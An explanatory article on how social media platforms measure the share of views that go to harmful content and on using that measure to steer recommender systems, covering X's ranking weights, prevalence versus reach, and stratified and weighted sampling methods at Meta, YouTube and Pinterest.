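# Measuring the harmful content that recommender systems serve, and using the measure as a target

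## How feeds choose content and what a harm metric could do

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of a platform sees. Such systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). People post far more than anyone could look at, so the ordering determines much of what each person sees. Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, cites Instagram's own figure that users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. Posts that ranked low therefore went mostly unseen.

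Some of what recommender systems serve is harmful, such as hate speech, graphic violence or terrorist propaganda. In 2018, Facebook began publishing data on how often people view such content, and YouTube later added a similar figure. These figures are usually a small fraction of one per cent of views. A company can use such a figure to inform the public and also to try to steer its recommender, but a figure that informs the public well may be a poor target for the recommender.

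### One feed request, step by step

In August 2026 X released the production code of its "For You" feed, including the working weights. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that the release also includes the filters for content that breaks X's rules. The release lets readers follow a single request from start to finish.

When someone opens the app, the server first gathers candidate posts. The code's documentation (X, 2026) describes two main sources: recent posts from accounts the person follows, and posts from other accounts that a machine-learning search has matched to the person's past behaviour. Together they yield a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code. Before ranking them, the server removes some, such as duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts by authors they have blocked or muted.

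A model next predicts, for this person and each remaining post, how likely the person is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on, about sixty predictions in all. The ranker multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Narayanan gives a practical reason why platforms predict actions rather than, say, whether a post is worth the person's time. A platform may want revenue, or satisfied users who come back, but nobody has a good way to connect those aims to the choice of one post at one moment. Clicks and replies arrive immediately for every post, so platforms use them as proxies for those aims.

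*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian press report on the release, gives the weights for several actions. The table below applies four of them to two imaginary posts, using invented probabilities. Post A is a set of holiday photographs, and Post B is an insult aimed at a minority, of the kind that starts arguments.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: adds | Post B: probability | Post B: adds |
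|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.003% | −0.007 | 0.03% | −0.070 |
| Score | | | 0.108 | | 0.160 |

Post B is ten times as likely to draw a report but still easily ranks higher, because it is also three times as likely to draw a reply. It would fall behind only if its predicted chance of a report rose above about 1 in 1,900. After the release, some readers concluded from the weight of −234 that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day, explaining that the weights multiply probabilities, not counts. They said a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a small weight would have no effect.

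This penalty depends on each viewer's predicted reaction. A viewer who enjoys insults of this kind is unlikely to report one, so for that person the penalty is close to zero. A ranking formula can therefore give reports a large negative weight and still serve harmful posts to the people most willing to look at them.

After computing the sum, the ranker lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the person does not follow by 0.75. If the person follows Post A's author but not Post B's, Post B's score would drop to 0.120, which is still higher than Post A's. The ranker then picks the top 50 posts. A separate visibility filter checks these against X's safety labels and lets each one through, puts it behind a warning or drops it. The person receives 35 posts, and the other 15 are spares to replace any that the filter drops.

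Once a company removes a post, it can't appear in anyone's feed, however high its score. Ranking works on everything that is left, including rule-breaking posts that no reviewer or classifier has detected yet. Until such a post is detected, the ranker largely determines whether it gets ten views or a million.

Demotion lies between the two, in that the company leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. It can lower the post's score, or it can keep the post out of recommendations while followers still see it. X's visibility filter does the second, since it applies 26 fewer checks when the viewer follows the author. The effect of a demotion is hard to predict. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network in which people reshare what they see. Cutting each person's chance of seeing the post by 10% hardly changed its reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. This is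 a toy model, and he attaches no importance to the exact figures, but it suggests that someone has to count a post's views, because nobody can work them out from a published weight.

### Why platforms turned to the share of views

The obvious things to count are the posts a company removes and the complaints it receives. Neither shows what people saw.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a page about its statistics, *Content actioned*, that explains the problem with counting removals. If spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link, and Meta finds the link and deletes them all, the count of removed posts rises by 10 million. The increase mostly reflects the spammers' use of a crude method that was easy to detect, and it is the same whether people saw the spam a few times or thousands of times. When the attack ends, the count falls sharply, even if detection has improved.

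User reports have other defects. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the daily measurement system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. They point out that users under-report many harms, that some users do not report content they went looking for, and that rare kinds of harm produce too few reports to track. At Pinterest, the share of views that go to violating content (content that breaks the platform's written rules) correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed reports.

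In *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, Schultz (2018) rejected speed of removal as a measure, though outsiders have often asked for it. He argued that a piece of hate speech that people see a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than one they see 10 times in 30 minutes. Schultz, who ran analytics at Facebook, defined the quantity of interest as views of violating content multiplied by the impact of each view. He conceded that the company could count views but could not quantify their impact, so the published measure is based on views.

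Facebook later compared the result to air quality in a post titled *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*. The company measures the concentration of bad content in what people view, much as regulators measure the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air. The post gives four reasons why users see such content: the company detects it too late, takes time to review it, reviews it and decides wrongly, or never detects it. A count of views covers all four, which is an advantage over counting the company's own actions. But all four are failures of detection or review. The list omits the recommender, although the number also depends on how often it shows people such content.

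### Prevalence, exposure and amplification

Prevalence is the share of all content views that were views of harmful content, under a stated definition of harm. Dobi and colleagues write it as

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it is not. An item that nobody viewed adds nothing. One with a million views counts a million times. No company can label every item, so in practice it labels a sample and estimates the rest. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put the figure at 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. For hate speech alone on Facebook, Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, gave about 0.05%.

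Meta (2022) held that prevalence gives the best answer to the question "How safe is the platform?" It is a better answer than a count of removals, but because it is a ratio, it leaves out exposure, the number of harmful views. On a platform with a billion views a day, a prevalence of 0.05% means 500,000 harmful views a day. For this reason, Meta acknowledges in *Prevalence*, its current definition of the measure, that a small percentage can correspond to a large impact. Neither prevalence nor exposure shows how the harmful views are spread across people. That requires reach, the share of users who saw at least one harmful item in a period.

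None of these isolates the recommender's effect. Rosen credited the fall in hate speech both to removing posts and to reducing the distribution of posts that were likely to break the rules, and we cannot tell from the percentage alone how much each contributed. Amplification is the extra exposure that content gets under one recommender compared with a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed. It need not involve harmful content. For example, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2026), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, found that Twitter's algorithmic feed gave businesses, officials and others with the old verification badge less exposure than unverified accounts.

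The three quantities can move in different directions. Suppose we track a hypothetical platform for three months and know what a chronological feed would have shown the same people over the same number of views.

| Month | All views | Harmful views (exposure) | Prevalence | Harmful views under the chronological feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 800 | +200 |
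| February | 2,000,000 | 1,600 | 0.08% | 1,000 | +600 |
| March | 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.12% | 1,100 | +100 |

In February the platform doubles its traffic and switches to a ranker that optimizes more strongly for replies. Most of the new views are harmless, so prevalence falls, but exposure rises by 600 views and amplification triples. In March traffic drops back and the company withdraws the ranker, but a quarrel breaks out among accounts that many users follow. Prevalence is then at its highest and amplification at its lowest, while exposure is higher than in January. If the company published only prevalence, February would look like its best month, even though that was when its recommender was doing the most damage.

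Measures other than amplification are also useful. The people who saw the 1,200 harmful posts in March saw them whatever the cause, and measuring what users experienced requires a different number from measuring whether a change to the ranker helped.

### Four uses of a harm metric

The simplest use of a harm metric is to monitor it. Pinterest's system estimates prevalence every day and alerts an engineer when the weekly figure changes by more than a set amount. The product changes only if someone investigates and decides to change it.

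A company can also make the metric a guardrail, meaning a quantity it doesn't try to improve but that can block a product change if it worsens. Guardrails usually operate inside A/B tests, in which the company randomly assigns users to the current version of the product or a changed one and compares the groups over the same days. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups should come from the change or from chance, and the company can calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be. Suppose a new set of weights raises time spent by 1% and prevalence by 5%. Without a guardrail the change would probably ship, whereas with one somebody would have to argue for it. Such decisions come up often because platforms frequently adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observes. Twitter had already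 changed its published table once by the time that analysis appeared.

When the metric is a team goal, people are expected to lower it. YouTube called its version the primary metric for its responsibility work across the company, and Pinterest tracks prevalence against periodic targets. The goal doesn't specify a method, so the team may train better classifiers, hire reviewers, demote more posts or ask for a different ranker. It may also lower the number in ways that do nothing for users.

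The last use is to put harm into the ranking objective, so that the ranker weighs it against likes and replies on every request. Prevalence cannot go into the formula directly, because it describes millions of views and the company learns it only after labelling a sample, whereas the ranker needs a value for one post within a fraction of a second. The company instead uses a risk score, a classifier's estimate of how likely the post is to be harmful, and gives it a negative weight. It then measures prevalence but optimises the risk score, so the method works only to the extent that serving posts with lower scores also lowers prevalence.

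All four uses require a company to estimate the share of views that are harmful. This is difficult because the share may be only 5 in 10,000, and the people or models that label the views make mistakes. Even a good estimate may not work as a target, because a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). For example, until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and according to Narayanan, misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread until the company switched to watch time.

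Facebook and YouTube have both described the share of views that go to harmful content as their most important or primary measure in this area. A company could say this in good faith and still base every decision about its ranker on engagement, so an outsider would need other evidence that reducing harm is a goal of the design.

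## Deciding what counts as harm and what to count

Before a company can estimate how much harm it serves, it has to decide which content is harmful and what to count. A survey of 1,625 children aged 11 to 17 in Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) illustrates how much these decisions matter. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, asked whether the children had seen anything online in the past four weeks that was inappropriate and made them feel upset, scared or uncomfortable, and 24% said yes. When Ofcom listed kinds of harmful content, 73% said they had seen at least one, and 31% said they had seen at least one of the kinds that UK law treats as most serious.

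The trend also depended on which question was asked. Between spring and late 2025, the 24% figure fell from 29%, which looks like an improvement, and the 73% figure rose from 70%, a change too small to mean much. But the share of children who were always or mostly happy that what they saw suited their age fell from 81% to 74%.

### Which content is harmful

The narrowest definition of harmful content is content that breaks the law. A company cannot loosen the law to improve its figures, and two platforms in the same country face the same definition. But the people who label content cannot rule on whether it is illegal, as a court can. *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023) uses "illegal" to mean only that content may be illegal, and does not apply a criminal standard of proof. The law also differs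 between countries, and plenty of legal content hurts people.

For children, the UK's Online Safety Act also covers some legal content. Services must prevent children from seeing its top tier of content, which consists of pornography and content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. A second tier includes bullying, hateful and violent content. Ofcom's 73% figure excludes body stigma and depression content, although 45% of the children had seen at least one of them. According to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), the regulator has since recommended adding both to the second tier. If that happens, the same survey answers could produce a higher figure.

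Meta and YouTube publish figures for content that violates their rules. Written rules give labellers something to check each item against, and the company can remove what they find. But such a figure omits harmful content that the rules allow. Arturo Bejar, an engineer who led user safety at Facebook and later advised Instagram, gave an example in a 2021 email to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Bejar 2023, *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*). Someone had commented "Get back to the kitchen" on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars. The comment upset her deeply, but Bejar thought it was far from breaking any rule. He asked whether enforcing rules might address only a single-digit percentage of what was harming people. He did not know the answer, and he wrote that the company did not know how much of the content that users experienced as harassment or racism broke its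 rules. A company that writes its own rules can also lower its figure by changing them.

If the aim is to steer a recommender, borderline content may matter more than violating content, because it stays up and the ranker continues to influence how many people see it. In Facebook research from 2018 that Bejar disclosed, users rated borderline content as just as harmful as violating content. Howard and colleagues describe borderline content as harmful content that a service permits but that is "very close to the threshold", so labellers need a second written boundary that defines how close it must be. It makes sense to count borderline and violating content separately. If a company then relaxes a rule, some content moves from the violating count to the borderline count, and readers can see both change.

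Some content may be harmful only when repeated. A teenager may be unaffected by one video about dieting but harmed by a hundred in a week. TikTok calls this "Concentrated Content". The usual prevalence formula cannot measure this harm, because each item gets a single label regardless of what else the viewer has seen. A company would have to assess many views together, for example by counting the people for whom dieting made up more than a tenth of the videos they saw in a week. Somebody has to choose the topics and the threshold, and Ofcom's survey offers little help because it does not yet separate one-off from persistent exposure.

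Finally, a company can let users judge what is harmful. In the summer of 2021, Instagram's well-being team surveyed users about 22 issues, using the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Users could report a comment that no rule forbids, or say that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves. They could also report app crashes or too many ads, which have little to do with harmful content. Relying on users' judgement also misses harm that people don't recognise or don't mind. For example, someone who seeks out videos that encourage starvation may not call them a bad experience.

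A survey answer also rarely identifies a post that a company could remove or demote. For daily use, the company therefore needs a written definition that labellers can apply to items. Survey answers are more useful for finding what that definition leaves out.

### Views and time

Meta has had to make several decisions about what counts as a view. The company records one view when a post appears on someone's screen, and another when the person clicks to enlarge a photo or video. A post with ten photos counts as one view. Reviewers check the whole post, so a view can count as violating even if the offending photo never appeared on that person's screen. Reading a comment is neither kind of view, so the remark to Bejar's daughter might have gone uncounted even if it had broken a rule. When Meta puts a warning cover on graphic content, the metric includes views from before the cover was added.

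The prevalence metric covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but the remaining views could still change the result substantially. If prevalence were 0.1% in nine tenths of views and 1% in the uncovered tenth, the true average would be 0.19%, almost double the published figure. The metric also excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, so it could fall to zero without any reduction in harm there. In the BEEF survey, 68.6% of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week said it had happened in private chat.

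For rare harms, Meta often finds too few violations to estimate prevalence and gives only an upper limit. An upper limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda would mean that no more than 4 views in 10,000 contained it. The real number might be 3 in 10,000 or 3 in a million. Meta warns that these limits can shift by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in prevalence, so a drop in the limit is poor evidence of progress.

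Meta acknowledges that the metric relies on the assumption that impact is proportional to views, so a post that someone scrolls past counts as much as a video that the person watches to the end. Counting time instead would give the video more weight. Suppose 1,000 of a million views are harmful, which makes prevalence 0.1% however long each view lasts. If the average across all million views is ten seconds, harmful items take up 0.01% of people's viewing time if people watch each one for a second, and 0.6% if they watch each one for a minute.

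Measuring exposure by time can mislead, because a graphic image can shock someone in a second and a video may keep playing while nobody is watching. But time helps when comparing formats. Suppose two people each see one harmful video in an hour. If one watches six ten-minute videos and the other swipes through 240 fifteen-second clips, the harmful share of views is 1 in 6 for the first and 1 in 240 for the second. A platform that moves from long videos to short ones can therefore report a large fall in prevalence while its users encounter harm as often as before. Counting harmful views per hour of use would avoid this.

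### Reach and concentration

Many people care more about reach, which is how many users saw anything harmful at all. It depends heavily on which users the calculation includes. Among children who had seen harmful content, 53% told Ofcom that they had seen some on TikTok, far more than named X. But only 14% of children used X. Among each service's own users, the shares were nearly equal, at 61% for X and 60% for TikTok. The first comparison helps a regulator find where most exposure happens, and the second better indicates the risk to a child who opens the app.

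Reach counts the people who see harmful content, whether each sees one item or a hundred. EconoTimes reports that Ofcom's statutory review in October 2026 found no significant change in the share of children exposed during the first nine months of the new child-safety duties, and notes that the measure did not show how often each child saw harmful content. A child who used to see fifty harmful items a month and now sees five still counts as exposed. Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2026) for the review had also asked for data on frequency.

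If 1,000 users view 1,000 items each, and 1,000 of those million views are harmful, prevalence is 0.1%. The table shows three ways the harmful views could be distributed among the users, to illustrate what prevalence and reach each leave out.

| Distribution of the harmful views | Prevalence | Reach | Harmful views seen by the ten most exposed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to each user | 0.1% | 100% | 10 |
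| At random | 0.1% | about 63% | about 44 |
| 100 to each of ten users | 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 |

In the last row, one in ten of the items that those ten people see is harmful. Prevalence doesn't reflect this, and reach makes the row look like the safest of the three. The first row is worst if content does most of its damage the first time someone sees it, as it may with a video of a killing, while the last row is worst if the content harms through repetition.

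Personalised feeds probably push exposure towards the last row, because rankers use people's past responses to predict what they will respond to next. A company should therefore publish a figure on the most exposed users, such as the number who saw more than ten harmful items in a week. A random sample of views will not provide this figure, since it seldom contains two views by the same person. The company has to sample people and examine many views for each of them, which costs more and intrudes further on their privacy.

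Surveys can also understate how much harmful content the most exposed people see. BEEF asked how often users had met each issue in the past week, and the highest answer was "10+", which the researchers counted as 10 when they calculated averages. The ten users in the last row would have looked a tenth as exposed as they were. Asking about frequency still changed how the issues ranked. Seeing too many political posts ranked 12th by the share of users affected, but 7th once the researchers multiplied that share by frequency.

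Averages across all users also hide differences by age. In the same survey, 57.3% of 16- and 17-year-olds reported at least one of the issues they were asked about, compared with 31.2% of people aged 45 and over.

### Severity weights

A plain count of harmful views gives an insult the same importance as a video encouraging suicide. A company can change this by giving each kind of harm a weight:

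weighted prevalence = Σ wₖVₖ / V

Here Vₖ is the number of views of harm type k, wₖ is its weight, and V is the number of all views.

Suppose a platform has a million views a month. In January, 900 are of insults and 100 are of suicide content. In February, the numbers are 700 and 200. Unweighted prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.09%. If a view of suicide content counts ten times as much as a view of an insult, weighted prevalence rises from 0.19% to 0.27%. If it counts twice as much, weighted prevalence stays at 0.11%. Whether February was better depends on whether one view of suicide content is worse than two views of insults, which can't be determined by collecting more data about views.

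The UK's legal tiers rank harms roughly but don't measure how much worse one tier is than another. Users' own ratings might provide that measure. In a regular survey called TRIPS (Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey), Facebook asked people whether they had experienced a problem in the past seven days and how intense it was. In the early 2021 dashboards that Bejar disclosed, the share of respondents who reported a problem ranged from under 4% to nearly 40%, depending on the problem. The share of affected people who called the experience intense varied much less, mostly between 40% and 60%. Weights based on those ratings would differ by a factor of about 1.5, so they would seldom change a decision. They would also average over everyone affected, and so reveal little about the few people for whom an experience was devastating.

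Heavy weights also create a statistical problem, because the most serious harms are often the rarest and the hardest to estimate. Suppose nudity has a prevalence of 0.19% and a weight of 1, while terrorist propaganda has a prevalence between zero and 0.04% and a weight of 10. The weighted total could be from 0.19% to 0.59%, and nearly all of the uncertainty would come from the estimate for propaganda.

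Meta avoids weighting different harms in public by reporting each type of violation separately. This is better for publication because readers can apply their own weights. Inside the company, whoever approves or rejects a new ranker that reduces insults but increases suicide content still has to weigh one against the other, and it is better to write the weights down beforehand.

### Comparing view rates with surveys

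A company may report that 0.1% of views are harmful while a regulator reports that 73% of children saw harmful content in four weeks. It is tempting to conclude that one of them must be wrong, but both figures can be true. If each view independently has probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing at least one harmful item in n views is

reach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For someone who views 100 items a day at a prevalence of 0.1%, this gives about 10% after one day, 50% after a week and 94% after 28 days. On the same assumptions, a prevalence of just under 0.05% would be enough to produce Ofcom's 73%.

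In practice, a user's views of harmful content are not independent of each other, and when they cluster among fewer users, reach (the share of users who see any) falls. If all the harmful views went to a tenth of users, reach over 28 days would be only about 10%, with prevalence still at 0.1%. So we cannot calculate reach from prevalence without knowing how harmful views are distributed across users.

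The definitions differ too. Ofcom relied on what children remembered and how they classified it. Bullying content, which 62% reported, included people spoiling a game on purpose or leaving others out of a chat. The survey covered WhatsApp and Roblox as well as social feeds, and only 35% of the children who had seen harmful content said they came across it while scrolling their feed. Meta's figure covers people of all ages around the world, applies the company's own rules and excludes private messages. The arithmetic shows that the two kinds of number are compatible, but it doesn't confirm either.

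BEEF's headline figure also depends on which issues the survey counted. The survey asked almost 240,000 Instagram users about their experiences, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. Bejar told Zuckerberg that 51% of users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days. Each person answered questions about only five of the 22 issues, chosen at random, so the figure would have been higher if the survey had asked everyone about all of them. The issues included ads and crashes, and leaving those out would have lowered the figure.

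The email also gave 21.8% as the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had been the target of bullying that week. Bejar later explained that this was a share of only those who had reported at least one bad experience. They made up 54.1% of the age group, so the corrected figure for the whole group is roughly 12%.

People inside Meta disagreed about how much such surveys should count. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reports that, according to Bejar and a colleague, managers who had built careers on improving prevalence did not welcome the suggestion that the approach wasn't working. Meta's spokesman called it absurd to see a conflict between the two methods and said the company acted on both.

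The methods suit different jobs. BEEF sized its sample to detect a difference of one percentage point between two groups of users, but prevalence figures often change by hundredths of a point, so a survey of that kind would miss the effect of most changes to a ranker. It can still reveal a problem with the prevalence figure. If prevalence falls for several years and users keep reporting the same bad experiences, the company should check whether its definition excludes what is troubling them, or whether the remaining harm has become concentrated on fewer people.

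## Drawing a sample of views and computing prevalence

Tens of millions of different items can receive views on a large platform in a single day, according to Dobi and colleagues. Once a company has defined harm, it has to choose which items to label.

Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views and having reviewers label the post shown in each one. The estimate is the share of sampled views that showed a violating post. Posts with more views are more likely to be sampled, so they automatically count for more.

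### Why a plain random sample falls short

Suppose a platform has a million views in a day and 999 of them are of harmful content, so prevalence is 0.10%. A random sample of 10,000 views will contain about ten harmful ones, but by chance it could easily contain five or fifteen. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(P(1 − P) / n)

where P is the prevalence and n is the number of labelled views. Here the result is 0.10% ± 0.06 percentage points. Prevalence could fall by half and the company might not notice.

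The precision of a prevalence estimate depends almost entirely on how many harmful items are in the sample. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, an account of YouTube's method, Liu (2019) says that about 100 are needed to keep the error within 20% of the estimate. Finding 100 takes 100,000 labels at a prevalence of 0.10%, and 33 million at a prevalence of 3 in a million. For YouTube's rarer violations, random samples usually contained no violating videos.

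A sample with no harmful views still gives an upper limit on prevalence, the kind of figure Meta publishes for rare harms. If 7,500 random views contain no terrorist propaganda, the company can be 95% confident that the prevalence of such propaganda is below 0.04%. To halve that limit, it needs to label twice as many views.

A company needs a very large sample to estimate the prevalence of even the more common harms within a narrow range. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026. A plain random sample would need more than a million labels to produce a range that narrow.

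### Sampling risky views more often

For some violations, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them. If people saw more violations in Groups than in Feed, for example, Meta would give each view in Groups a higher chance of selection. In this method, called stratified sampling, the company divides views into strata, samples each stratum separately and combines the results, weighting each by its stratum's share of all views.

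Dividing views by where they happened requires no classifier, but the gain can be small. Suppose Groups had 20% of views and a prevalence of 0.3%, while Feed had the other 80% and a prevalence of 0.05%. Even the best split of labels between the two would narrow the margin of error by about 9%.

A classifier's risk score can separate views much more sharply. Suppose it divides the million views from the earlier example into 10,000 high-risk views, of which 9% are harmful, and 990,000 low-risk views, of which 0.01% are harmful. The first stratum then contains 900 harmful views and the second contains 99. The table shows three ways to allocate 10,000 labels.

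| Sampling plan | High-risk labels | Low-risk labels | Harmful views expected in the sample | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 100 | 9,900 | 10 | ±0.062 |
| Best split | 2,243 | 7,757 | 203 | ±0.025 |
| In proportion to risk | 9,009 | 991 | 811 | ±0.062 |

The best split follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Each stratum gets labels in proportion to its number of views multiplied by √(P(1 − P)), where P is the prevalence within that stratum. The margin of error falls by 60%, and a plain random sample would need about 61,000 labels to reach the same margin.

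The sample in the last row contains four times as many harmful views as the best split, but its estimate is no more precise than one from a plain random sample. Only 991 labels come from the low-risk stratum, which has 99% of all views and a tenth of the harm, so the company learns too little about it. Liu shows that when harm is rare and the score is an accurate probability, each item's best chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by the square root of its risk. In this example, a high-risk view is 900 times as likely to be harmful as a low-risk one, so it should be about 30 times as likely to enter the sample.

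The company then has to correct for oversampling the high-risk stratum. Suppose a sample drawn with the best split contains 202 harmful views from the high-risk stratum and one from the low-risk stratum. The raw share is 203 in 10,000, or 2.03%, about twenty times the true prevalence of 0.10%. To correct it, the company weights each label by the number of views it represents, which is 10,000 / 2,243 = 4.46 in the high-risk stratum and 990,000 / 7,757 = 127.6 in the low-risk stratum. The estimated number of harmful views is therefore 202 × 4.46 + 1 × 127.6, or about 1,028 out of 1,000,000, a prevalence of 0.103%.

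YouTube uses the same approach with five strata. Four cover ranges of the risk score, and the fifth holds videos that don't have a score yet, such as new uploads. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, reports that the company adjusts the number of labels each stratum gets every day, based on the violation rates it found there over the previous 90 days. Google paid for this assessment, and Barnett, a statistician at MIT, worked from descriptions of the method without access to the data or code. He tested the design on an invented population with a prevalence of 0.2% and 4,000 labels a day. The daily estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a plain random sample. Averaged over a quarter, the estimate had a margin of error of ±0.011 points, close to the ±0.010 that YouTube published for late 2020.

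These calculations assume that every sampled item gets labelled. Reviewers may label the riskiest items first so that the company can remove them sooner, which leaves mostly low-risk items unlabelled. If half the low-risk labels in the example were missing and the company left those items out, its estimate would rise to about 0.19%. It can avoid this by calculating the violation rate within each stratum and weighting the rates by the strata's known shares of views. Liu recommends this method, but warns that it fails if harmful items take longer to review than harmless items with the same score. YouTube waits 14 days after a quarter ends before it calculates the figure.

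### Pinterest's daily procedure

Stratified sampling treats every view in a stratum alike. Pinterest instead gives each item its own chance of selection. Every day it counts the views of each item that anyone saw and looks up the item's risk score in the models it already uses to enforce its rules. An item without a score gets a stand-in, such as the day's median, so that new content can still enter the sample. Dobi and colleagues then give item j the weight

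wⱼ = Cⱼᵃ × (sⱼᵇ + ε)

where Cⱼ is the item's number of views, sⱼ is its risk score, and ε is a small positive floor. The exponents a and b, which the paper calls ν and γ, set how strongly views and risk affect the chance of selection. With a = 1 and b = 0, the risk score has no effect, and the result is equivalent to sampling views at random. With both at zero, an item that one person saw is as likely to be chosen as an item that a million people saw. A value of a between 0 and 1 reduces the pull of very popular items.

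The item's chance of selection on any one draw is its share of the total weight:

pⱼ = wⱼ / Σ wₖ

where the sum runs over all items that people viewed that day. Pinterest doesn't need to hold all of them in memory to draw the sample. As each item streams past, the system generates a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U) / wⱼ, and keeps the m items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results, so they are more likely to stay.

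This shortcut never selects the same item twice, but the formulas below assume that repeats are possible. The difference is usually small when the sample is a tiny part of the population. It matters more when a few items have a large share of the views, and Pinterest can then use a related estimator that divides by each item's chance of appearing anywhere in the sample.

A large language model labels each sampled item according to the written policy. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would also start using AI tools to measure prevalence. At Pinterest, the risk score affects which items get a label but is never used as the label, because the metric would then miss whatever the enforcement models miss.

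From the m labelled items, Pinterest calculates

θ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

where θ is the estimated prevalence, i runs over the sampled items, and Yᵢ is again 1 for a harmful item and 0 for any other. The top of the fraction, once divided by m, estimates the number of harmful views on the whole platform. The bottom does the same for all views. This is the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator, based on a method from 1943.

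A small example in Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a set of course notes, shows why dividing by the chance of selection removes the tilt. Three farms produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, a total of 42. Suppose we can visit only one of them, chosen at random with chances of 30%, 20% and 50%. Dividing its harvest by its chance gives 36.7, 30 or 50, depending on the farm. None of these is right, but their average over many repetitions is

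0.3 × 36.7 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 42

The selection chances cancel, so the average would be 42 whatever chances we had chosen, as long as none was zero. The floor ε keeps them all above zero. Without it, an item with no chance of selection could be harmful and popular, and the estimate would never include it.

The cancellation makes the estimated totals correct on average. Their ratio can be slightly off in a small sample, but the error shrinks as the sample grows. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. When Pinterest updates the models behind the score, it calculates prevalence with the old and new versions and checks that the two estimates agree within the margin of error.

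### The confidence interval

To calculate a margin of error, Pinterest measures how far each sampled item pulls the estimate from its final value:

rᵢ = (CᵢYᵢ − θCᵢ) / pᵢ

A harmful item has a positive rᵢ and a harmless one a negative rᵢ, and they add up to zero. The pull is strongest for a harmful item that had many views but a small chance of selection. The 95% interval is then

θ ± 1.96 × √(Σ rᵢ² / (m(m − 1))) / X

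where X is the average of Cᵢ / pᵢ over the sample, which estimates the platform's total views. This interval covers only the luck of the draw and leaves out mistakes by the labeller.

The formula can also give an interval that is too narrow. In the worked example, the best split puts 7,757 labels in the low-risk stratum, where the expected number of harmful views in the sample is less than one. About 46% of such samples will contain none. The formula then calculates zero sampling error for that stratum, and the company would estimate prevalence at roughly 0.090% with a margin of ±0.012 points, less than half the true ±0.025.

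Liu also found, in simulations built to resemble YouTube's data, that intervals of this kind missed the true value too often until the sample reached about 100,000 labels. YouTube instead uses the stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary observations to each stratum, so that finding no harmful items doesn't count as proof that there are none. In the simulations this interval was slightly too wide, which is a safer error because it makes a company less likely to claim progress that hasn't happened.

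### How far to tilt the sample

Over a year of daily runs, Pinterest compared sampling by both views and a risk score with sampling by views alone. For the same number of labels, using the risk score multiplied the share of harmful items in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. Pinterest doesn't name the areas and keeps their absolute prevalence confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether an elevenfold increase means going from 1 harmful item per 10,000 sampled to 11, or from 100 to 1,100.

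A sample can contain a higher share of harmful items without giving a more precise estimate, as the last row of the earlier table shows. Pinterest's evidence on interval width comes from a simulation of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were harmful. Using the risk score made the interval 46% narrower, about the same improvement as collecting 3.4 times as many labels. The simulated harm was about ten times as common as hate speech was on Facebook in Rosen's figures, so the gain could be different for rarer harms. For real videos on YouTube, Liu reports more than three times as many violating videos in the sample and an interval over 30% narrower, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to simulations.

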